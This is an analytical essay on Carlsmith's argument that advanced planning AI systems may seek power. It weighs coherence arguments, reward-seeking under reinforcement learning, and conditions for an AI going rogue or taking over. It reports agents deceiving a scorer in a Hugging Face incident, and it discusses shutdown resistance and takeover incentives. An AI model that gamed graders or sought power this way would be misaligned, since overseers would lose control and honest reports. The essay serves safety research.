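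So training can make a system gather resources even if it doesn't plan, but this kind of resource-gathering is limited, because a habit of locking away ramps is useful only where there are ramps. A planner that knew why controlling the ramps helped could look for an equivalent, such as a password or a supply of money, in a new situation.

### Language models trained on long tasks

A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights and learns only about its game. A language model has learned a great deal about money, laws, computers and people before reinforcement learning begins. If that training teaches it to choose actions for their consequences, it may start using this knowledge in plans.

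Learning to predict text doesn't directly teach a model to choose actions for their later effects. Training compares each predicted token with the one that came next, regardless of what the text would lead to. In reinforcement learning on a long task, such as repairing a program, the model may write thousands of tokens and run dozens of commands before a grader scores the result. The score then affects the probability of all those choices. If attempts that begin with reading the error log succeed more often, the model will become more likely to read the log first, because of a score given many steps later.

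Training of this kind could produce planning, as it apparently did in Sokoban, or a routine of reading the error log whether or not the log is relevant. As long as the routine works, a score for the final result doesn't distinguish it from planning.

The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens planning is suggestive. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of route with the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose reasoning abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning sometimes includes corrections of its own mistakes, which its developers called "aha moments". But Bush and colleagues could edit their agent's plan and see its moves change, while a written correction by itself doesn't show what caused the final answer.

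More recent experiments have looked inside language models but leave the effect of reinforcement learning unclear. Hanna and Ameisen found in 2026 that planning increased with model size, but model size is a separate factor from reinforcement learning. The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues used a single finished model, so they can't show which stage of training taught it to plan. A better design would follow Bush and colleagues, who saved their Sokoban network after every million steps of early training and checked when its plans appeared. Researchers could save copies of a language model throughout its reinforcement learning and give them all the same tasks, including some in which the usual routine would defeat the goal. If later copies improved on those tasks as well as on ordinary ones, the training would probably have strengthened planning and not only routines.

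Whether such training makes a model pursue reward is a separate question. Turner says he hasn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, and language models may be an unfavourable case for his argument. From the start of training, a model that has read about tests and graders can consider what a grader will accept, which the CoinRun agent could never do. Developers also train language models on many different tasks. Turner concedes that such broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, but he argues that it would select just as strongly for a model that simply did each rewarded activity.

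By his definition, a reward optimiser would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident came close to this when they worked on ways to deceive the scorer. But most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators classified wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, which would also have helped them complete their exercises. They may have cared about the score because they thought a high score was their assignment.

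Other evidence is mixed. Models increasingly referred to being tested during the anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which suggests they were paying more attention to how someone would judge them. But Marks and colleagues had not noticed their persona account becoming less reliable during 2025. None of these findings compares how strongly the same model pursues reward before and after reinforcement learning.

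An evaluator could use Turner's definition to make that comparison. The evaluator would explain a fault in the grader to a coding agent, then let it choose between a repair that fixes the program but that the grader would wrongly reject, and one that leaves the program broken but that the grader would pass. If copies from late in training chose the broken program much more often than early copies did, even when the user had plainly asked for a working one, training would have strengthened the pursuit of reward. Without such a result, an evaluator can treat reinforcement learning on long tasks as a reason to expect some planning, but should not assume that the plans aim at reward.

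## Whether planning towards objectives presupposes coherent goals

Carlsmith's definition requires an agent's plans to aim at something, even if not at reward. Critics doubt that trained networks have objectives in a sense strong enough for his argument. A network might have only tendencies that appear in some contexts and not others, with no consistent ranking of outcomes across contexts.

Suppose Max bargains hard whenever a factory quotes a price, agrees to any price once an email mentions safety, and ignores both price and safety when discussing delivery dates. Within each kind of conversation, we could describe Max as pursuing an objective and predict its replies fairly well. But there is no general answer to whether a bigger budget would help Max achieve "its objectives", because the three tendencies don't combine into a ranking of outcomes.

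This matters because the argument has to predict what a system would do with an opportunity to gain a great deal of power, and its developers have probably never seen it in that situation. The tendencies it showed throughout training may not continue there, and calling them objectives assumes that they will.

Carlsmith says he tried to define planning and awareness so that such predictions would be valid, but that looser versions may not support them, and that people may switch between weak and strong versions as they reason. For example, an evaluator might count Max as a planner because it tries another factory when one declines, and then predict that Max will resist being turned off because planners protect their objectives. Trying another factory requires an aim that lasts an afternoon, but the prediction requires one that still affects what Max does when nobody is discussing steel.

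### What the word "objective" suggests

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel says he is nervous about relying on the concept of an AI system's objectives. A planning process could in principle produce any behaviour, but he thinks that describing planning as "in pursuit of objectives" makes readers imagine something activist and single-minded. He gives the example of a couch potato, who plans without being like that, and not because they are stupid, care only about the next five minutes or are unable to consider certain actions.

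Garfinkel doubts that relaxed people depend on a delicate balance of objectives, or that they would start grabbing power if someone slightly changed what they wanted. Building a similarly relaxed system by choosing its objectives might seem very hard, and he compares it to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that it barely moves, when one misplaced rocket would send it flying. He would often rather talk about a system's behaviour and the learning and planning processes that shape it.

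Carlsmith replies in the review that a couch potato does have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding the gym, and that describing only behaviour can lose predictive value. He also thinks the comparison changes once the couch potato can outperform humans at science, strategy and hacking, because it would then pursue the same objectives with far more ability. But he concedes that excellent scientists can be like couch potatoes in many respects, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more power-seeking.

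Another of Garfinkel's examples is a system that learns from human feedback to avoid violence and to avoid a door marked "FIRE EXIT". Its training environment has only one such door, and in a new building the system still avoids violence but walks through other fire exits. The system plans and is misaligned, but its misalignment gives it no obvious use for power. Carlsmith suggests in reply that objectives about outcomes may be more closely tied to power-seeking than objectives about how to act, and he says his definition deliberately covers both. So a system can meet his definition of planning even if its objectives give it little reason to seek power.

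### Agents that only approximate agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) raises a similar doubt about the broader notion of goal-directedness. She compares ordinary goal-directed systems with a utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number and always does whatever it expects to score highest. A utility maximiser has reason to control anything that could affect its score.

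No physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculations are too large. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising utility, including people. Her spectrum of pseudo-agents has a thermostat near one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows further along, and much further along, a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

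She imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these rules, it might tidy a house reliably. It would not discover strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent unless some of its rules happened to make it examine itself. Carlsmith's predictive standard would probably exclude this robot, because treating it as a planner would give bad predictions if someone moved the walls.

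Grace's more difficult case is an AI system that tries to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts the market and makes strategic plans, but it behaves as a person in that job would, which doesn't include building technology to control everyone's brains. An evaluator would have to count this system as a planner. If it were good enough at business and understood power, it would be an APS system, although Grace sees no reason to expect it to try to take over.

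She also doubts that buyers will want systems near the maximising end. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. If maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to choose systems that maximise less. They might still choose systems closer to maximisers than is good for everyone else, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

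### Money pumps

The main theoretical reason to expect systems to move towards the maximising end is a family of coherence arguments. According to these, an agent whose preferences don't fit together will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation (Shah, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, 2018).

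*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

Suppose the gym also charges 50 cents for every change of membership, and the assistant prefers the original $5 membership to the evening one by enough to pay the fee. The example then becomes a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it poorer with nothing gained.

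| The assistant gives up | It receives | Total fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| Basic membership, $5 a week | Membership with classes, $7 | $0.50 |
| Membership with classes, $7 | Evening membership, $6 | $1.00 |
| Evening membership, $6 | Basic membership, $5 | $1.50 |

After three changes the assistant is back where it started and has lost $1.50. A hundred rounds would cost $150. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign classes a higher number than basic, evenings a higher number than classes, and basic a higher number than evenings.

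An assistant with consistent values can't fall into this trap. If it thinks the basic membership is worth $8 a week to its user, classes $9 and evenings $7, subtracting the prices leaves $3, $2 and $1. So it buys the basic membership and refuses the rest.

The mathematical result most often behind these arguments comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns agents that choose between gambles, and Thornley names its four conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity:

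- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

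If an agent satisfies all four, then for some utility function u, it always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. The gym assistant violates transitivity.

### Why the theorems don't produce power-seekers

Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it in fact makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to everything else. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she began with less money, but no one has tricked her, because she wanted the trip. The gym assistant might similarly enjoy agreeing to things. So we can't infer that a system will gather resources, or do anything else in particular, from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

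Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he says that writers often cite theorems according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, but that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is about agents that satisfy the four conditions, and doesn't show that all other agents are liable to follow dominated strategies.

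An agent can violate completeness, for example, and still avoid exploitation. Suppose Max has offers from a cheap factory and a reliable one, and has no preference between them. If Max were indifferent, a $100 discount from the cheap factory would make it prefer that offer. But Max still has no preference after the discount, because it has no rate at which it trades money against reliability. Max therefore seems exploitable, since it could swap the discounted cheap offer for the reliable one, then swap the reliable one for the cheap offer without the discount, and lose $100.

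Max can avoid the loss by never accepting an offer that is worse than one it has already given up. It then makes the first swap and refuses the second, so it loses nothing, although no utility function represents its preferences. But Max has to remember what it has given up, and without its notes it could still lose the $100.

Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that even if advanced AI systems avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that they will act as though they were maximising expected utility. Many arguments for power-seeking assume that artificial agents are well modelled as optimising goals, and Thorstad cites Bales for doubts about that assumption. An agent also needs protection only from the trades it will actually be offered, so a purchasing agent with circular preferences about gym memberships won't lose money because of them if it is never asked to trade them.

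### The pressure that remains

In a 2021 essay, Grace defends part of the coherence argument against Shah. She agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but says it can still make some behaviour more likely. She adds that an observer can always invent a utility function that fits what a system did, even while the system's actual preferences conflict. She illustrates this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second is likely to drive off once its passengers agree.

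The pressure to resolve such conflicts can come from the system itself, from its makers or from competitors. Suppose a man refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then his AI assistant buys him one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant may be coherent, but together they spent $2 more than they needed to, so the man has a reason to change it.

Grace expects a system that makes itself more coherent to end up with goals close to those it started with. For example, a system willing to trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to adopt an unrelated goal. She also expects it to waste less, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She therefore guesses that becoming more coherent usually makes a system pursue its existing goals more forcefully.

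Nobody knows how strong this pressure towards coherence is, but human behaviour suggests it may be weak. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent, and cites the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second means the reverse.

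An agent's attempt to make its preferences coherent can also fail. In her 2022 essay, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It remains just as incoherent, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

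Coherence pressure is thus a reason to expect a trend towards coherence among systems that have preferences and can revise them. High capability alone does not show that a system is coherent.

### Three replies on Carlsmith's behalf

Carlsmith can reply that none of this undermines his definition, which requires neither utility maximisation nor constant objectives. An agent with circular preferences about gym memberships can still plan a trip to San Francisco. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the argument depends on the coherence theorems.

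But a definition that assumes less also supports fewer predictions. If Max's objectives may change with its circumstances, the fact that power would promote its present objective doesn't show that it will pursue power next week. Carlsmith doubts that there is generally a well-defined answer to what an arbitrarily capable version of an agent would do. He thinks there is no single "omnipotent Joe", let alone an omnipotent MuZero. This doubt is in tension with his warning about applying extreme ability to a couch potato's objectives. He suggests instead asking how a system would behave after a particular improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining.

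His 2023 report *Scheming AIs* offers the further reply that messy goal-directedness may be enough. A messy system's pursuit of a goal is spread over many overlapping habits and rules of thumb, with no separate planner that consults a separate goal. People seem to be a bit like this, yet some have started wars and overthrown governments.

The human example shows that messy agents can seek power. It is weaker evidence that they do so by default, because their mix of motives includes some that get in the way. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system trained to refuse certain actions might have similar scruples. But messiness could also make those scruples unreliable, as when the fire-exit system failed to recognise a new door.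 Whether messiness makes a system safer depends on which tendencies carry over to an unfamiliar opportunity for power, and finding that out takes experiments.

The remaining reply gives up the disputed concepts altogether. In a footnote, Carlsmith restates the argument roughly as follows:

1. A system behaves in ways that promote a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
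2. We should expect this behaviour to generalise to some new circumstance.
3. In that circumstance, seeking power would promote the same type of outcome.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power there.

These steps don't mention agency, objectives or planning. Suppose a trading program has made money in thousands of different market conditions, and one day it could make more by breaking into a competitor's computer. According to the restatement, it will break in if its profitable behaviour generalises that far.

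The argument then depends almost entirely on step 2, as Carlsmith says. He adds that the case is weaker if developers selected the system for making money without observable power-seeking, since the restraint might generalise too. A version of the trading program built from reflexes would probably just keep making its usual trades.

Garfinkel points out in his review that a chess program doesn't need to plan in order to protect its queen, because it can learn to do so by playing enough games. Useful steps can therefore emerge without agency, but learning them takes practice that others can see. He imagines a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, and judges that someone would probably stop him before he learned how. A planner can work out a method in advance and get it right the first time. The restatement gives no equivalent reason to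 expect a system to take new and competent steps towards power in a situation it has never met.

The restatement also loses Carlsmith's way of separating misaligned behaviour from incompetence, which depends on objectives. He is willing to drop that distinction if necessary and talk only about unintended behaviour. He suspects that a general ability to promote some outcome may require something like planning and strategic awareness anyway. If so, the restatement describes the same systems in different words, though it usefully draws attention to how a system generalises, which researchers can test.

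### Measuring coherence in language models

One way to look for coherent goals is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether the choices fit a ranking. With three outcomes there are eight possible patterns of choice, and two of them are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A much lower rate is evidence of a ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models' pairwise choices and reported that the models' preferences were surprisingly coherent and became more so with scale.

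Such results show consistent answers, which may be different from consistent aims. If a model has to pick one of two outcomes, indifference isn't an available answer, so a slight bias towards certain words could look like a preference. The model could also reproduce a ranking common in human writing and never act on it. The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because it revealed a preference without asking the model for one. But completing a sentence about a coin doesn't show that the model would work towards an outcome over several days.

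In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues examined models' mistakes instead. They gave a model the same task repeatedly and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same on average, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

average squared error = bias² + variance

They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose three agents each get four attempts at ordering 100 tonnes of steel (the numbers are invented).

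| Agent | Tonnes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 80, 80, 120, 120 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| C | 100, 100, 140, 140 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Two agents, A and B, can have the same average squared error even if A always misses in the same direction and B's misses vary. Advanced systems that fail like A may be competently pursuing the wrong thing, while failures like B's look more like accidents. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, meaning more like B's. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent.

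This is evidence against the idea that scale alone will make language models consistently pursue a fixed goal. It doesn't show that they lack goals within a single run. Agent B might have tried to save storage space in two attempts and to please the factory in the other two, carrying out a sensible plan each time. Low incoherence doesn't show that an agent has a goal either, since agent A may just have misread a unit of weight.

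Behavior that depends on context can still be predictable. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied had no constant goal, but they could predict most of its choices. *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* may both be right, because a model could rank outcomes consistently in short answers and act inconsistently during long tasks.

### How long an objective has to last

An agentic planner needs only enough coherence to carry a plan through, and its objective may disappear when the task ends. The planner has a reason to seek power only if the objective lasts long enough for that power to help achieve it.

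Suppose Max could spend three hours getting access to a database that would save it an hour a day. If its objective lasts T days, the net benefit is T − 3 hours, so Max would lose two hours if the objective lasted one day and gain seven if it lasted ten. Larger kinds of power usually take longer to acquire. If Max needed 60 hours to gain control of the purchasing department's budget, and this saved two hours a day, it would take 30 days to recover the time spent.

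Some power takes little effort to gain, though, and even a short-lived objective can make it worth taking. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose from objectives tied to one set of exercises. Coherence of this kind can support Carlsmith's fourth premise, at least for incidents smaller than the ones he has in mind.

Permanent disempowerment differs because something has to keep holding the power. A single lasting goal would be enough, and many short-lived goals might be too, if each new one gave the system a reason to keep the power it already had. For example, Max could lose interest in steel and start buying glass, and the database would be just as useful. But a system whose goals kept changing would have less reason to make long investments, and its later plans might undo its earlier ones.

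The lasting goal doesn't have to be in the weights either. Max's scaffold can keep an objective in place for months by repeating an instruction, even if the model would drop the objective without it. Thousands of separate runs may also form the same goal whenever they meet the same kind of situation, with no memory of one another.

An evaluator could test how far an agent's objectives extend by offering it something useful only in a later, unrelated task. For example, while looking for steel, Max might find a password that wouldn't help with that search but would help with next month's search for glass. If Max saved the password in its notes without being told to, and took other such opportunities, then at least some of its objectives would extend beyond its current task.

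## Whether the three properties are separable, well defined and sufficient

An agent whose objectives last only an afternoon can still be an APS system, although it has little reason to gather much power. An evaluator may therefore learn less than expected from classifying a system as APS. How much they learn depends on whether the three properties are distinct, whether people use the definition to mean the same thing, and whether a system with all three would seek power.

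### Which combinations are possible

Carlsmith defines strategic awareness only for agentic planners. This rules out two of the eight combinations that three yes-or-no properties would otherwise allow, those with awareness but no planning.

| Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A thermostat |
| Yes | No | No | A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist |
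| No | Yes | No | A chess engine that searches ahead |
| No | Yes | Yes | A mediocre office assistant that understands budgets, managers and its own off switch |
| Yes | Yes | No | An automated chemist that plans experiments using models of molecules and nothing else |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An automated executive that outperforms human ones |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | None, by definition |

The protein program is a debatable example because it does only one step of biological research, and an evaluator might reasonably say that advanced capability requires automating much more of it. The office assistant is a clearer example. It plans with an accurate picture of what a bigger budget would bring, but it isn't good enough at anything to get one against people's wishes.

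Since strategic awareness implies planning, Carlsmith could delete planning from his definition without changing which systems belong to the class. Garfinkel, in his review for Open Philanthropy, called the three-part definition "a bit inelegant" and wanted to merge parts of it. But testing for planning separately shows why a system falls outside the class. The protein program and the chess engine both lack strategic awareness, but only the chess engine plans. A world model that covered people and computers might therefore make the chess engine strategically aware, while it would only give the protein program more information.

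### Why the properties may arrive together

Some of these combinations may be rare among advanced systems. In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith imagines a system that arrives on a new planet and has to build a car out of strange materials before a deadline. He finds it hard to see how anything could do this without predicting the results of its actions and choosing between them. Garfinkel agrees that planning is often far more efficient, but not that it is necessary. He says that with enough experience, a version of AlphaGo that couldn't plan could match the standard version. But nobody has experience of the new planet, so the link between capability and planning is probably strongest for new problems and weakest for tasks such as translation, where developers have a vast supply of examples.

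Planning and awareness are linked because good plans depend on accurate predictions. The knowledge a task requires often also covers ways of gaining power, as with the autonomous weapon that has to predict which actions will kill people. Garfinkel thinks that if planning emerges during training, instead of engineers building it in, keeping awareness from developing too would probably be very hard in some circumstances.

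Because the properties are linked, multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong probability that a system has all three. Suppose an evaluator gives a future system an 80% chance of having each property. If the properties were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if the evaluator thinks that a system with advanced capability is 95% likely to plan, and that one with both properties is 95% likely to be strategically aware, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72%.

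Planning and awareness can't be independent, because every strategically aware system is a planner. An 80% chance that the system is aware already reflects any doubt about whether it plans, so multiplying by another 80% for planning counts that doubt twice. If capability is independent of the other two, the chance that the system has all three properties is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The evaluator's figure of 51% is correct only if the last 80% is the chance that the system is aware given that it plans.

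People can make the same mistake with the argument's six premises. Carlsmith's collection *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a survey of 21 superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. One question was whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the risk directly. Garfinkel's probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, but he wrote that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He was sympathetic to the idea that splitting the argument into so many steps had biased his answer downwards.

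### How far the reviewers disagreed about meaning

Twelve reviewers besides the superforecasters estimated the chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. Carlsmith's estimate was 65%. The table lists the reviewers' estimates and their main comments about timing and the definition of APS systems.

| Reviewer | Estimate | On timing | On the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
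| David Wallace | 10% | Expected longer timelines | |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | Expected longer timelines | |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | Expected longer timelines | Wanted clarity about planning and modular systems, and distrusted "objectives" |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | | |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | | Wanted clarity about strategic awareness |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | Wanted more discussion | |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | | |
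| David Thorstad | 75% | | Wanted clarity about planning and the scope of awareness |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | Median of 2030 | |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Expected shorter timelines | |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | Thought demand for machine learning might slow | |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | | Hesitant about the definition |

The highest figure is uncertain because the computer scientist may have meant "over 0.99%". If so, the highest estimate is 90% and the lowest is about 1%.

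Most of the spread in the reviewers' estimates seems to come from disagreement about timelines. The reviewers with the three lowest clear estimates all expected progress to take longer than Carlsmith did. The four who had doubts about the definition gave 30%, 65%, 75% and over 99%, so those doubts didn't consistently raise or lower estimates. Without those four, the estimates still range from 10% to 90%. This is only a rough test of whether the definition matters, since people can understand a term differently without noticing, and nobody gave estimates under two definitions. Open Philanthropy also chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, so the spread may be wider than it would be among experts in general.

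Carlsmith's exchange with Kokotajlo is mostly about timing too. They discussed how likely it was that training with a trillion times more computing power would be enough to produce APS systems. Carlsmith's answers implied about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. They agreed that the trends in language models would probably continue for a while, but disagreed about whether a model that predicted text as well as a human, and did better than humans on multiple-choice tests, would be an APS system. A more precise definition would have helped with that question, but they would still have had to predict what the larger models could do.

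### Two meanings of planning

Carlsmith's disagreement with Garfinkel about planning was partly about what the word means. For Garfinkel, a planner in the strict sense can improve its decisions without learning anything from experience. A chess player may see an obvious move, then find a better one by thinking longer. AlphaGo can do something similar if its tree search has more time. Without the search, its network processes the board once and produces a move, so extra time makes no difference. Garfinkel therefore doubted that such a network planned at all.

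Carlsmith would count the network as a planner if, during that single pass, it did something like simulating the results of its moves and chose its move partly on that basis. To distinguish his meaning of planning from Garfinkel's, he imagined a system that gets a problem, runs its simulations and answers, and then gets the same problem again. As he understood Garfinkel, this counts as planning only if the first round can improve the second answer, which his own meaning doesn't require. He called Garfinkel's kind "Ben-planning" and his own "Joe-planning".

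Garfinkel allowed that a network might plan in the looser sense in a single pass, but only if it had a huge number of layers. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in a chess network running without its search, which is evidence that moderately large networks can do some of this. Whether that network counts as a planner still depends on the definition, since it can meet Carlsmith's and fail Garfinkel's stricter test.

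The choice of meaning also affects whether language-model agents qualify. If Max works out a good way to compare steel prices and saves it in its notes, it can start from there the next day, so it passes the stricter test. Without the notes, it might have to work out the method again and would then pass only Carlsmith's looser test. Carlsmith concedes that the stricter kind is more dangerous in one respect, because a system that changes its own way of acting without new data is more likely to surprise people. He keeps the looser meaning because it is enough that a system notices, while modelling the results of its actions, that power would help.

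Garfinkel also questioned whether the class should include large collections of separate models, such as an automated corporation. He expected the study of institutions to be a better guide to these than human psychology, and he was more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking came only from interactions among many systems. Carlsmith shared this optimism and granted that Google, though an agent in some sense, is not a "really big/powerful human". But he kept collections in the class because he didn't want readers to assume that a modular system had none of the problems he described.

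In one of his replies, Carlsmith clarifies that "today's world" in the capability condition means the world of 2021, so a system could belong to the class even if everyone else had improved their defences by the time it existed. An evaluator who uses the world at the time of the test is therefore changing the definition and should say so.

The class is still useful despite these problems. Garfinkel considered it a large improvement on "AGI" and "transformative AI", and he most wanted the report to clarify a different concept, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The definition is clear enough to exclude AlphaGo and thermostats, though whether it includes language-model agents will depend more on how people interpret it.

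### The prediction that membership supports

Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he focuses on planners with strategic awareness because they can notice and respond to incentives to gain power. So if such a system has problematic objectives that some form of power would help it achieve, it can recognise this and may plan to get that power.

Carlsmith warns against sliding from a weak version of a concept to a strong one, and this can happen with all three properties at once. Suppose an AI customer-service agent out-persuades experts in short written chats, tries another web page when one doesn't load, and finishes urgent replies before a planned shutdown. On lenient readings, it might have all three properties. But we couldn't conclude from this that the agent would spend months trying to win control of its company if its objectives were bad. That would require persuasion with lasting effects,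 plans that last for months and an understanding of how companies work, none of which these behaviors demonstrate.

### Carlsmith's later conditions

Carlsmith has since set out what a system would need, beyond the three properties, before it sought power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he listed conditions for an AI to try to take over the world and said that much the same conditions apply to milder acts, such as interfering with a shutdown. In an essay of February 2025, he restated them for "rogue" behaviour in general, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. He divides them into conditions on agency, motivation and incentives.

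| Condition | What it adds to the APS definition |
|---|---|
| Agency: able to plan | Nothing |
| Agency: planning drives the behaviour | The system must be acting on a plan in this particular case |
| Agency: coherent execution | The system must not abandon or undermine the plan later |
| Agency: considers rogue options | The system must actually think of a plan to gain power |
| Motivation: consequentialism | The system must care at least a little about some outcome in the world |
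| Motivation: long enough time horizon | The system must care for long enough to gain the power and use it |
| Incentives: going rogue looks best | The system must prefer its best rogue plan to its best alternative |

Considering rogue options requires more than strategic awareness. Carlsmith's example is a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would be profitable and nothing in the sociopath's values counts against it. Such a person knows enough to form the plan but overlooks it, and an AI system could do the same. Coherent execution can also fail, as it does when people resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.

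The 2021 definition includes systems whose objectives are only about how to act, but the consequentialism condition excludes them. A system can meet the condition without valuing an outcome for its own sake. For example, it might only want to act as an ideal judge would approve, and the judge might approve of bringing about some result.

This list covers advanced capability under the system's options, not as a separate condition, because a more capable system has more ways to gain power and a better chance of succeeding.

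To explain incentives, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success. If she succeeded, she would have to live under a false identity in another country. Her decision depends on four attitudes. Satisfaction is how much she likes keeping her job and staying honest. Ambition is how much she wants the money in those circumstances. Inhibition is how much she objects to the lying and stealing required. Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt. The 2024 version counted the probability of success as a fifth factor.

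In a simplified form, stealing is the better option for her if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is her chance of success, A is ambition, I is inhibition, F is failure aversion and S is satisfaction. Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 60 and S is 20 (the numbers are invented). At a 50% chance of success, the left side is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, so she keeps her job. At 90% it is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 60 = 57, and she steals the money. If her inhibition were 90 instead of 30, even a 90% chance would give only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, and she would stay honest. The money is useful to her in all three cases.

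### Why the incentives are least certain

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because customers want AI that can run a company or carry out a week-long project. In 2025 he thought that existing agents could already plan, act on their plans, carry them through and care about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether they considered rogue options or had a long enough time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the unlimited future. But a system might come to care about it by accident, for example by interpreting harmlessness as a duty to prevent harm at any time.

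He finds the argument that incentives will favour going rogue much less clear. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic version depends on a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. For such a system, most of the factors in the employee's decision stop mattering. It can ignore the risk of failure because it is almost certain to succeed. It can also avoid most of its inhibitions by finding a method they don't cover, such as misleading people in a way that its own concept of lying doesn't include. Even a slight preference for the results of takeover is then enough to give it an incentive to go rogue.

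When takeover is harder, a slight preference may not be enough. Bostrom imagined an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. Taking over can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the attempt isn't worthwhile if it has a 1% chance of ending with someone destroying the paperclip.

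Inhibitions are also more likely to prevent a takeover when takeover is harder. If the only routes involve hacking data centres and deceiving people, training that discourages hacking and deception might block them all, even if imprecise. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether developers can shape motivations well enough.

Even an easy takeover could be unattractive. He imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. Taking over the world would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction, so they might well stay at home and accept being slightly less sure that the paperclip gets made. A commenter on his 2024 essay adds that an AI could sell its labour lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips. The better such peaceful options are, the more a takeover must offer to be worth choosing, however likely it is to succeed.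 Another commenter replied that AI systems might take over peacefully, for example by persuading people to submit to them.

### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

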